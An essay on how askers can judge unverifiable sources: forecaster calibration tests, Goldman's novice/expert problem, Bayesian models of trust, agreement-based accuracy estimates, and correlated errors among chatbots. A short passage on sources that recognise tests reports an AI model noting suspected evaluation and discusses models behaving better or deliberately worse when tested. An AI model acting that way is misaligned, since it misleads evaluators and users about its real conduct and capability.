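Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, proves the result another way by imagining a game against a rainmaker trying to spoil the forecasts. If Bob knew the rainmaker's plan, including the odds of any random choices in it, he could announce the true probability each day. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a basic result about games between two opponents, then implies that some random method works against every possible plan. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N. For example, 1,000 days, or nearly three years, are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

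A better test will not help Alice if she judges Bob only on his forecasts and what actually happened. Sandroni (2003) proved in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* that if such a test reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it on any sequence of outcomes. Shmaya extended the result to tests that go on for ever.

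Real charlatans may still find it hard to pass. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) point out in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* that these general proofs show that a method for passing exists, but not how to construct it. They also prove that Alice can avoid the result when two conditions both hold, though neither is enough alone. She and Bob must know that the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a bent coin, and she must have an endless supply of data.

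*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) avoids it by requiring Bob to provide a complete theory before any data arrive. The theory must give the chance of rain after every possible run of weather, including runs that never happen. For ten days, that is 1,023 forecasts. For each theory, Alice chooses a set of infinite weather sequences to which the theory gives a total probability of zero. However the weather begins, some sequence in the set begins the same way. She rejects the theory if the real weather is in the set.

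The true theory therefore passes with probability 1. But however Bob randomises, there are sequences on which he is sure to fail. The test needs endless data, though Olszewski and Sandroni also give a version that can reject a theory after a finite time, with a small risk of rejecting the true one.

They do not claim that an ignorant forecaster will probably fail, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. If Bob can list finitely many theories, one of which is true, he can be almost certain to pass without knowing which one it is. The test proves that cheating cannot always be safe, which interests theorists more than it helps someone choose a weather app.

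### Comparing forecasters and making them pay

Someone choosing a weather app can set the easier task of finding the better of two. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) compares the probability each forecaster gave to the weather that followed. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and one forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain while the other always gives 10%. Over one wet day and one dry day, the first gives the actual weather a probability of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and the second gives it 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. After five wet days and five dry days, the ratio is about 135 to 1 in favour of the first, so the asker can tell which forecaster to prefer even though neither is right.

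Alice could also offer terms that only a real expert would accept. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose paying each of two experts the difference between their Brier score and their rival's, plus a small bonus. An expert who knows the true probabilities can expect to gain. An ignorant one who always plans for the worst will refuse, because the rival might know the truth. But two ignorant experts who agree to give identical forecasts will each collect the bonus.

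Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, argue that an expert is often someone who knows how to find things out, and that Alice can use this to test a single person. Suppose a drug has either a 75% or a 25% chance of succeeding in a trial, depending on which of two theories is right. Alice pays Bob £45. He names the result he thinks less likely, success or failure, and pays her £100 if it happens. If Bob is a charlatan who finds the theories equally plausible, he has a 50% chance of paying, so he expects to lose £5 and should refuse. A specialist who starts out equally unsure can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times out of four. This cuts the chance of paying to 37.5%, for an expected gain of £7.50 before the cost of the study.

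A charlatan who is confident in one of the theories will still accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan. If the experts cannot learn anything more before they answer, such a contract deters no charlatans.

### Sources that recognise a test

A source that recognises a test can behave differently during it, even without knowing how the asker will mark the answers. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Some AI models can also recognise tests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety evaluations that it suspected it was being tested.

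Recognising a test does not give a model facts it lacks, so detection matters less for a quiz than for a test of honesty or care. A model that takes more care when it detects a test will get better results than its users see, while deliberately doing worse will make it look less capable than it is. An asker can make detection harder by mixing test questions with real ones and wording them the same way. Croesus's test was easy to recognise, because his messengers had no other plausible reason to ask the oracle at Delphi what the king was cooking.

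## Judging a source whose answers cannot be checked

A juror at a trial hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed. The juror cannot check either explanation, has never met the engineers and cannot test them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how someone in this position could have good reason to believe one expert over the other while remaining a novice.

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Some modern philosophers hold that it is reasonable to believe what people say unless there is a reason not to. That rule does not help a juror when two engineers disagree, because the juror cannot believe both. The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman replies that people can often find evidence about a speaker even when they cannot judge what the speaker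 says. For example, someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes shut can reasonably believe a passer-by who describes the traffic, but not after opening their eyes and seeing that the passer-by is blindfolded.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if a novice can. "The bolts failed through hydrogen embrittlement" is esoteric to most jurors, while "it was windy that night" is exoteric. An esoteric statement can become exoteric. Today only an astronomer can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone on the street there will be able to see whether it happens.

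Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

To be convinced directly by an argument, a novice has to judge whether its premises are true and whether they support the conclusion, which usually takes expertise the novice lacks. But the novice may still learn which expert knows more from how they argue. If two engineers testify, and one answers every point the other makes while the other never answers back, the first probably knows more. To use this evidence, a juror has to hear both sides at length and be able to tell an answer from an evasion. Goldman puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, because a witness can be coached to reply that way.

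Appraisals include degrees and professional licences as well as one expert's opinion of another. To use them, the novice must know whose approval is worth having. Goldman treats a qualification as a form of agreement, since examiners award it to people who use the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider basic, so a diploma in astrology shows that its holder agrees with the astrologers who awarded it.

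The other three kinds make their own demands. Agreement among experts helps only if the novice has reason to think they did not simply copy one another, and evidence of bias only if the novice can find out what each expert stands to gain. A track record requires outcomes that a novice can see, such as an eclipse or a repaired car. Goldman thinks it may be the best evidence of all, partly because it can support the others. If a surgeon's patients visibly recover, a novice has some reason to trust the people that surgeon trained, and the surgeon's opinion of other surgeons. (Each step weakens the evidence, since a fine surgeon may be a poor teacher.)

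### The case for giving up

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that this evidence fails novices when they most need it, in long public disputes, such as those over climate change and Covid, where both sides have speakers who look like experts.

In such disputes, a practised debater with a weak case may have an answer to everything, and may well seem more convincing than a scientist who seldom speaks in public. Both sides can also produce people with excellent qualifications. Campaigners who cast doubt on climate science had the support of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and set up their own institutions and prizes. Even a visible success may not answer the novice's question. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

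Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when an expert in one field judges a question in another. Such judgments are often unreliable because expertise transfers poorly between fields. Levy's central argument is that a novice who decides between two experts is doing much the same thing with even less knowledge. Recognizing a trespasser can also take expertise. If a physicist denies that people are warming the climate, a novice might dismiss them because physics is a different subject, but climate science relies on a lot of physics.

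Levy accepts that people use Goldman's evidence and that it can lead them to knowledge, but they use it to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a cranks' institute will trust its fellows, just as someone who trusts a university will trust the people it gives degrees to, and checking the fellows' credentials more carefully will not help.

This last point is a serious difficulty for Goldman, but it does not justify abandoning the problem. Levy remarks that if a track record could settle a dispute, people would usually have used it to do so already. If so, the disputes that last are an unrepresentative sample, and novices may do quite well with the rest. A householder choosing between two electricians, for example, is unlikely to be the target of an organised campaign. Levy also asks for evidence that would show why one novice's trust is justified and another's is not, but a juror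 who has to vote can make do with evidence that is somewhat better than a coin toss.

Levy would rather change the signs people rely on than teach people to read those signs better. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, trade associations, stock exchanges and laws partly replaced personal reputation. Levy wants similar arrangements to make reliable news sources and real experts easier to find, but admits that whoever ran them might abuse their power.

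### Paying for an expert

Being rich does not guarantee that a novice will get good advice. Dairy farmers in the 18th century knew that people who had caught cowpox did not seem to catch smallpox. During a smallpox outbreak in 1774, a Dorset farmer called Benjamin Jesty scratched the arms of his wife and two children and rubbed in pus from a cow with cowpox. None of the three caught smallpox, then or in later outbreaks. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in May of the same year, although he could afford the most respected doctors in Europe.

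If the king had offered a fortune for protection against smallpox, he would have attracted many quacks and could not have told Jesty apart from them. Jesty's evidence would not have helped much, since three people can easily escape a disease by luck. In general, a buyer who cannot recognise expertise cannot reliably buy it. The programmer and investor Paul Graham makes the same point about design: a car company run by people with bad taste cannot fix its ugly cars by hiring a great designer, because its managers will not know which designer is great. Learning the subject first does not entirely avoid the problem, because the buyer then has to choose a teacher.

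A buyer who cannot check a source's answers can pay for results instead. This works when the buyer knows which results matter and can see whether they have happened. The king could have promised the money to anyone whose patients caught smallpox much less often than similar people who had gone untreated. That would have worked, but he would have needed to know how to make a fair comparison, which itself takes expertise. Someone who wants to protect a warehouse can ask a security consultant to open its lock, and will learn that the lock is weak if it opens in ten seconds. But a burglar may go in through a window, and a buyer who knows nothing about burglary may not think to ask about the windows.

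A little knowledge can save an asker from the worst advice, because choosing between two answers is often easier than working one out from nothing. An afternoon's reading may be enough to rule out the most obvious frauds, but probably not to tell a good expert from a mediocre one.

### Authority and style

A sign of expertise helps identify experts only if they show it more often than other people do. Suppose 80% of real physicists write in a way that sounds like physics to an outsider, and 20% of cranks do too. By Bayes' rule, sounding like physics multiplies the odds that a writer is a physicist rather than a crank by 4. If cranks learn to sound like physicists as often as physicists do, the multiplier falls to 1, and the style no longer helps an outsider tell them apart.

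Magnus argues that because of chatbots, readers can no longer take fluency as a sign of knowledge. Sociologists distinguish *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in the language of a subject, from *contributory expertise*, which is the ability to do the work. In people, the two tend to go together, because it is hard to learn to talk like a physicist without picking up some physics. A chatbot is trained to write like experts, so it can keep their style even when the content is wrong.

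Magnus drew examples from the ChatGPT of 2023, and chatbots now make far fewer mistakes. An asker should therefore start with more trust in them, but style is still not a useful sign that a reply is right. If 95% of a chatbot's right replies sound expert and so do 95% of its wrong ones, an asker learns nothing from how a reply sounds, however rare the wrong ones are. Style has also become a less useful sign of what human writers know, since someone who knows no physics can ask a chatbot to write a letter that sounds as if they do.

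A source's style can mislead an asker. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied people who used chatbots to look for information and had fact-checking tools available. A warm manner made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers.

Magnus also considers authority, the trust people give to an established source such as a respected encyclopedia. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot have authority because it has no concern for the truth. This is less convincing, because a thermometer has no concern for the truth either, yet a cook can reasonably defer to one with a good record. Magnus is also willing to believe a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, though the website has no beliefs or sincerity. Magnus's better argument is that a chatbot's reliability varies too much, both between questions and over time, for any single figure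 to describe it. A chatbot's record would therefore take a lot of work to keep up to date, but keeping one is still possible.

Someone must at some point have compared any such sign with the facts. Researchers may find, for example, that certain patterns of speech or eye movement are more common when people are lying. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) point out in *Knowledge through social networks* that a juror who relies on such a finding is relying indirectly on past cases in which somebody learned the truth.

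### Plausible and implausible replies

The asker can also consider whether the reply seems likely. Magnus thinks an absurd reply from a chatbot is a good reason for doubt, but a plausible one is no reason for belief, because a chatbot does not show which of its statements are guesses. That is too strong for models that state their confidence, since the studies reviewed by Yona and colleagues found that stated confidence helps somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

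Suppose an asker is 90% sure that a claim is true. They consult an unfamiliar source that is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or random (right half the time). The source says the claim is false.

A good source would contradict the asker 18% of the time, either because the claim is true and the source is wrong (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) or because the claim is false and the source is right (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). A random source would contradict the asker 50% of the time. A contradiction therefore lowers the chance that the source is good from 50% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.50), or about 26%. It lowers the asker's confidence in the claim less, from 90% to 79%.

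The asker does the same calculation when they are the one in error, and so marks the source down for a correct answer. Someone who knew that the claim was false would instead raise the chance that the source is good to 64%.

The asker has still not reasoned badly. If nine in ten of the beliefs they are 90% sure of are true, then about 26% of the sources that contradict those beliefs will be good. But if the asker is overconfident and only 60% of those beliefs are true, then 46% of the contradicting sources are good, and the asker dismisses far too many of them.

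The next table shows how the asker's confidence affects the result.

| How sure the asker is of their own answer | Chance the source is good if it agrees | Chance the source is good if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 57% | 40% |
| 90% | 62% | 26% |
| 100% | 64% | 17% |

The bottom row is a known-answer test, and the rows above it are weaker versions of that test. In the top row, the asker has no idea of the answer and most needs a good source, but cannot tell from the reply whether the source is good.

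An asker can judge a source better by combining several replies. If the source contradicts the asker on three separate matters, each of which the asker is 90% sure about, the chance that the source is good falls below 5%. But this assumes that the asker's mistakes are independent. If the asker learned all three claims from the same bad book, the contradictions are much weaker evidence against the source.

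People do seem to reason this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave people short claims, such as that drinking plenty or, less plausibly, taking valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. The speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. In the first pair of experiments, 99 people judged the claims and 131 judged the speakers. Across all the experiments, people trusted a speaker more or less depending on how expected the claim was, and gave a claim more or less weight depending on how reliable the speaker seemed.

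### Two models of trust

Philosophers have developed mathematical models of how an asker should revise a belief and their trust in a source at the same time. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two leading models.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann assume that a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Suppose the asker gives a claim probability h and thinks the source is reliable with probability r, and a random source would make the claim with probability a. If the source makes the claim, then

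new chance that the source is reliable = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

new probability of the claim = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r)).

Suppose the asker thinks a claim is only 10% likely, and r and a are both one half. If the source asserts the claim, its probability rises from 10% to 25%, while the probability that the source is reliable falls from 50% to 17%.

According to the first formula, trust falls only if h is less than a, meaning that the asker thinks the claim is less likely to be true than a random source is to make it. For a yes-or-no question, that usually means any claim the asker thinks is probably false. But an unlikely claim can also raise trust. Suppose someone has lost a key and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is in the piano stool, while a person guessing at random might name the stool 1% of the time. If a visitor says the key is there, the chance that the visitor is reliable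 rises from 50% to 83%, because a guesser would be even less likely to name the stool than the key is to be in it.

Few real sources fit the assumption that a source is either perfectly reliable or random. Merdes and colleagues defend it as a rough description of what an asker knows about a stranger, rather than of how the stranger's mind works. It has odd consequences when a source answers the same question more than once. If the replies are yes, no and yes, the asker must conclude that the source is random and ignore everything it has said, because a perfectly reliable source could not have contradicted itself.

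Erik Olsson's model allows for every degree of reliability from 0 to 1, including a source that is always wrong. The asker spreads their trust over all these possibilities. If the average is M, a source's claim changes the probability of that claim from h to

Mh / (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)).

The asker also multiplies the weight on each possible reliability x by xh + (1 − x)(1 − h), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The weight shifts towards high reliability if the claim was expected and towards low reliability if it was unexpected.

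Suppose the asker weights each possible reliability in proportion to its size, which gives an average trust of two-thirds. The source then makes a series of claims on separate subjects, each of which the asker thinks is 10% likely. Average trust falls from 0.67 to 0.55 after the first claim and to 0.45 after the second. Because it is now below one half, the asker treats the source's next claim as evidence for the opposite. After hearing a third such claim, the asker thinks it is about 8% likely instead of 10%. Bovens and Hartmann's asker would never do this, because the worst source they allow for is one that answers at random.

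Taking a source's claim as evidence for the opposite may be sensible with a used-car dealer who always praises the worse car. But it is dangerous with a source that merely knows things the asker does not, because the asker would move further from the truth whenever the source said something true but surprising.

The order of the replies can also matter in Olsson's model. Suppose an asker with no opinion on a question and the same starting trust hears one source say yes three times and then no three times. The early yeses make yes seem likely, so the asker distrusts the source when it begins to say no, and ends up 56% confident of yes. If the noes come first, the asker ends up 44% confident of yes. An asker who kept their trust fixed would end at 50% in either order.

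An asker can avoid this by remembering every reply and redoing the calculation from the original assumptions after each new one. Merdes and colleagues object that the revised estimate of reliability would then play no part in judging later replies. That seems a smaller problem than they suggest, because the full calculation already takes into account how well the replies fit together. A bigger drawback is that hardly anyone remembers every reply.

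### Learning to trust by expectation

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used computer simulations to test how much an asker gains by adjusting trust in this way. Each simulated asker received ten replies about a single claim from a single source. One kind of asker revised their trust after each reply by Olsson's method, another assumed throughout that the source was right about two-thirds of the time, and a third knew exactly how reliable the source was. The source's true reliability varied from 0 to 1, and each combination of settings was simulated 1,000 times.

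Askers who started with no opinion about the claim ended up with about equally accurate beliefs whether or not they revised their trust in the source. When the source was very reliable, those who revised their trust did slightly worse. Merdes and colleagues later got almost identical results with Bovens and Hartmann's model, adapted to handle one reply at a time.

None of these askers could cope with a source that was usually wrong, although Olsson's method allows for one. Suppose a source answers the same question ten times and says yes seven times. This result is equally likely if the answer is yes and the source is right 70% of the time, or if the answer is no and the source is right 30% of the time. No strategy that uses only the replies can separate these possibilities, however many replies there are, so the asker's conclusion depends on how much they trusted the source at the start.

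Outside knowledge can sometimes help an asker judge a source whose answers cannot be checked. If 95% of claims of a certain kind are true and a source keeps denying one of them, the source is probably unreliable. In further simulations, the askers knew how often claims like the one in question were true. Those who revised their trust then did better with sources that were usually wrong, and they estimated a source's reliability most accurately when nearly all such claims were true or nearly all were false. But their beliefs were still often inaccurate. When the source was highly reliable, they did worse on these same kinds of claim than askers with fixed trust. They relied so heavily on what they expected that they almost ignored the replies, so they would dismiss a good source on the rare occasion when it correctly reported something unexpected.

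Fixed trust did well because an asker can eventually reach the truth without an accurate estimate of the source's reliability. If the replies are independent, the asker only needs to know whether each reply is evidence for or against a claim. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, but the asker assumes 60%. If eight out of ten replies are yes, the asker will be 92% confident of yes, which is too cautious but still favors the correct answer.

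Overestimating a source's reliability is riskier when there are only a few replies. If an asker assumes that a source is right 99% of the time but it is right only 60% of the time, there is about a one in six chance that most of its ten replies will be wrong, leaving the asker at least 99.98% sure of the wrong answer. Modest, steady trust is therefore safer than either extreme with a stranger who has given no sign of being worse than useless.

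The problem gets worse when askers talk to one another. In their 2024 paper, Hahn and colleagues simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 people who received evidence about a claim and, in some versions, shared their opinions. Revising trust in a source by how well its statements matched expectations again made little difference to accuracy. But it made groups more likely to split into people almost certain that the claim was true and people almost certain that it was false, even though everyone wanted only to be accurate. People who formed the wrong opinion early came to distrust those who contradicted it, and could even take their statements as evidence for it. Communication also made splits more likely, and combining it with this way of revising trust had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

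The splits became more common as the groups grew. Hahn and colleagues conclude that communication, not size alone, was responsible, because larger groups did not split more often when their members kept their trust fixed and never talked. That comparison is not very strong, since those groups never split at any size. The researchers also counted a group as split if it had just one person at each extreme, which is more likely to happen by chance in a larger group.

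Splits can also be hard to undo. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) followed groups of 50 over time. At first, people who talked and revised their trust approached the truth fastest. But when the evidence was right only 66% of the time, people who talked and kept their trust fixed later overtook them, because some of the groups that revised their trust had split into opposing camps. The researchers expect that even someone who talked to no one and kept their trust fixed would eventually do better than the people who revised theirs. That person would approach the truth very slowly, but would not keep discounting good evidence because it disagreed with an earlier mistake.

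## Comparing several sources

An asker who never learns the right answers can still put the same questions to several sources and see how often they agree. With at least three sources, this can be enough to work out how reliable each one is.

### Measuring reliability by agreement

Suppose a museum has a thousand undated photographs. Three volunteers, Ada, Ben and Cleo, go through them separately and decide whether each one dates from before 1914. Ada is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cleo 70%, but the museum doesn't know this.

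Two volunteers agree about a photograph if both are right or both are wrong. If they are right with probabilities p and q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

A volunteer's edge over guessing is 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. The museum can find the product of two volunteers' edges by counting how often they agree.

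| Pair | How often they agree (a) | Product of their edges (2a − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ada and Cleo | 66% | 0.32 |
| Ben and Cleo | 62% | 0.24 |

To find Ada's edge, the museum multiplies the two products that involve her and divides by the third, which gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Ben's and Cleo's edges cancel, which leaves the square of Ada's. Her edge is 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 for Ben and 0.4 for Cleo, so they are right 80% and 70% of the time.

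But 0.64 is also the square of −0.8. If all three volunteers had given the opposite answer about every photograph, they would have been right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and would have agreed exactly as often. The museum needs evidence other than the agreement rates to rule this out.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, gives the conditions for this calculation: at least three sources, independent errors, and sources that are right more often than wrong. Two sources are not enough, because Ada and Ben would also agree 74% of the time if one were perfect and the other were right 74% of the time. The museum also needs plenty of photographs, because after only 100, each agreement rate could easily be off by four or five percentage points, enough to make Ada and Ben look equally good.

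The general form of this method is older. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often different observers made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. The method starts with provisional answers, such as those most observers gave, and uses them to estimate each observer's error rates. It then works out new answers, giving more weight to the better observers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

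Dawid and Skene's method allows for more than two possible answers, and for observers who make some kinds of mistake more often than others. If Cleo tends to date photographs too early, for example, the method estimates separately how often she is wrong about older and newer ones. But as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, it assumes that the observers' answers are independent given the true answer.

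With many observers, counting every combination of answers would take far too many questions, because ten people choosing among four options can produce about a million combinations. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes how researchers avoid this by considering three people at a time. In *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), Fu, Chen and colleagues do the same with programs that label data. Two of these programs look for interviews with Bernie Sanders in television footage, one by detecting faces and the other by searching the captions. The team solves the museum's equations for every suitable group of three programs and averages the results.

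### When sources share their mistakes

Suppose Dan replaces Ben but just copies Cleo. Cleo and Dan then agree on every photograph, and each agrees with Ada on 66% of them. The products are now 1, 0.32 and 0.32, so the same calculation gives an accuracy of 100% for Cleo and Dan but only 66% for Ada, who is actually the best volunteer.

Agreement on all thousand photographs would make most people suspicious, but partial copying is harder to notice. If Cleo and Dan were each right 70% of the time and agreed on 85% of the photographs, the calculation would put their accuracy at 92% and Ada's at 69%.

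The museum could find the problem by bringing Ben back. Comparing Cleo with Ada and Ben gives her 70%, but comparing her with Ada and Dan gives her 92%. The two figures can't both be right, so some of the errors must be related. This check won't work if all four learned to date photographs from the same mistaken book about hats.

Photographs that are hard for everyone cause a similar problem even when nobody copies. Suppose three volunteers are always right about half the photographs and right 60% of the time about the rest. Each is right 80% of the time overall, but each pair agrees on 76% of the photographs, so the calculation gives an accuracy of 86%.

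Errors were not independent in Platanios and colleagues' tests either. The tests used programs that sorted phrases into categories, such as deciding whether "Monongahela" is a river. The programs looked at different evidence, such as spelling or nearby verbs, and their designers had tried to make their errors independent, but pairs of programs were still wrong together roughly nine times as often as independence would predict. When the researchers assumed independence, their estimates of the error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. They then used four programs instead of three, and looked for the error rates that would explain how often the programs agreed while assuming as little dependence as possible. This cut the average error of the estimates to 0.5 points and ranked the programs correctly in all 15 categories.

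### Counting votes

An asker who only wants the answer could skip these calculations and go with the majority. If three independent sources are each right 80% of the time, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such sources, the majority is right 94% of the time.

Asking one source the same question three times doesn't improve accuracy if the source repeats the same errors. If it is right 80% of the time, its three identical replies are still right only 80% of the time.

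A majority can also do worse than its best member. If Ada, who is right 90% of the time, votes with two independent volunteers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time. An asker who knows these rates should follow Ada even when both volunteers disagree with her. By Bayes' rule, her answer multiplies the odds in its favor by 9, while their two answers together multiply the odds against it by only about 5.4.

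### Do numbers count when people copy?

Agreement is one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence about experts, but Goldman warns against just counting how many people agree. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically is no better than hearing it from one.

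A follower who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time still adds nothing if they are just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong. A second opinion counts only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first person when that person is right than when they are wrong. This could happen because the second person saw the event, ran a separate experiment, or checked the first person's reasons for flaws. Goldman therefore thinks that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group that follows its leaders, and would not side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

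The philosopher David Coady disagrees. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his argument with the example of people who repeat a weather forecaster's predictions because they know the forecaster has a good record. These people may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology, so their agreement is evidence that the forecaster is worth listening to.

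Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time), and the chance of rain is 50%. If the forecaster predicts rain, the chance of rain rises to 70%. The asker then learns that a neighbour has decided to trust this forecaster. If the neighbour had an 80% chance of trusting a good forecaster and a 20% chance of trusting a useless one, the chance that the forecaster is good rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance of rain rises to 82%. A second neighbour who made the same judgment independently would raise the chance of rain to 88%.

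Coady is right that these neighbours count, but this does not refute Goldman's test. The first neighbour has a 59% chance of backing the forecast if it is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong, because a correct forecast is more likely to have come from a good forecaster. So the neighbour passes the test, while someone brought up from birth to believe the guru would not. But however many people trust the forecaster, the chance of rain cannot rise above 90%, because only the forecaster has studied the weather. Once the asker knows who trusts the forecaster, hearing them repeat tomorrow's forecast gives no further evidence.

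Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that whenever an asker could have predicted with certainty that several people would agree, their shared opinion is no more evidence than one person's opinion. In the example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people go by the way chickens strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either one. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and everyone else judges it to be male, it is equally likely to be either. The millions of opinions count as only one because they all come from the same method, even though nobody copied anyone.

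The asker often doesn't know whether two experts are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume they are unless there is evidence against it. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. Goldman's caution seems wiser, especially with chatbots, which are trained on much of the same text.

### Asking one chatbot several times

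Magnus argues that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. An asker could also consult more traditional sources, but Magnus wonders why anyone would then bother with the chatbot. One reason is that a chatbot can be a much quicker way to find out where to look. Someone who half remembers a line of poetry can ask a chatbot which poem it comes from, then check the poem in a book.

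Magnus's objection to repeated questions is too sweeping, because some of a chatbot's errors are not fixed. The chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai showed by its inconsistency that it did not know the date. A method called *semantic entropy* uses such differences to detect unreliable answers. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* describes how it works:

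1. Ask a model the same question several times.
2. Have a second model group the answers by meaning, so that "It's in Paris" and "It's in France's capital" count as the same answer.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

The usual measure of spread is the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, the entropy is 0 bits. If nine say Paris and one says Rome, it is 0.47 bits, and if the answers are split equally among five cities, it is 2.3 bits. High entropy is a sign that the model may be making up its answers.

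In its developers' tests, the method separated right answers from wrong ones about 10% more accurately than earlier approaches, such as asking a model to check its own work. But it is meant only for arbitrary errors. If a model has learned a falsehood from its training text, it may repeat it every time, in which case the entropy will be zero. The method also uses more computing power because the model has to answer each question several times.

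### Asking several chatbots

A second chatbot could catch a fixed error if it had not learned the same falsehood. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. They tested 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set, with 349 models and usually more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

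These comparisons with chance somewhat exaggerate how alike the models are, because people and models alike choose some wrong options more often than others. But that does not explain why some pairs of models agree much more than others. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An asker who picks the two best chatbots may therefore pick two that make the same mistakes.

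*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong. When models from both companies chose the same wrong answer, they usually did so with high confidence. The sample is too small to show much, and the questions may have been faulty, but the result suggests that neither repeating a question nor switching to another company's model will catch every error.

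Adding many more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Weak models could account for some of that gap, but a majority of 15 independent sources would be right 95% of the time even if each source were right only 70% of the time. The models fell short of this because, when wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

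At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers take to mean that the group "knows" the answer. That figure is much less impressive than it sounds. If each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. They used two methods to read each model's judgments from its internal activity. With the first, choosing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

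This is possible because the number of shared errors depends on the models' accuracy as well as their similarity. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept the same 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and the same 5% if their errors overlap as much as possible. An asker who replaces the second model with a less similar but less accurate one may gain nothing. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli's finding that nine leading models used as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

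Asking two chatbots is still better than asking one, even if they share some errors. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right more than 99% of the time. Suppose instead that they are both wrong on 4% of questions, four times the rate expected if their errors were independent, and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. An answer they agree on is then right about 97% of the time. They also disagree on nearly 14% of questions, which tells the asker that at least one of them is wrong. Magnus's "little better" is therefore too pessimistic for chatbots like these, though not for ones that share nearly all their errors.

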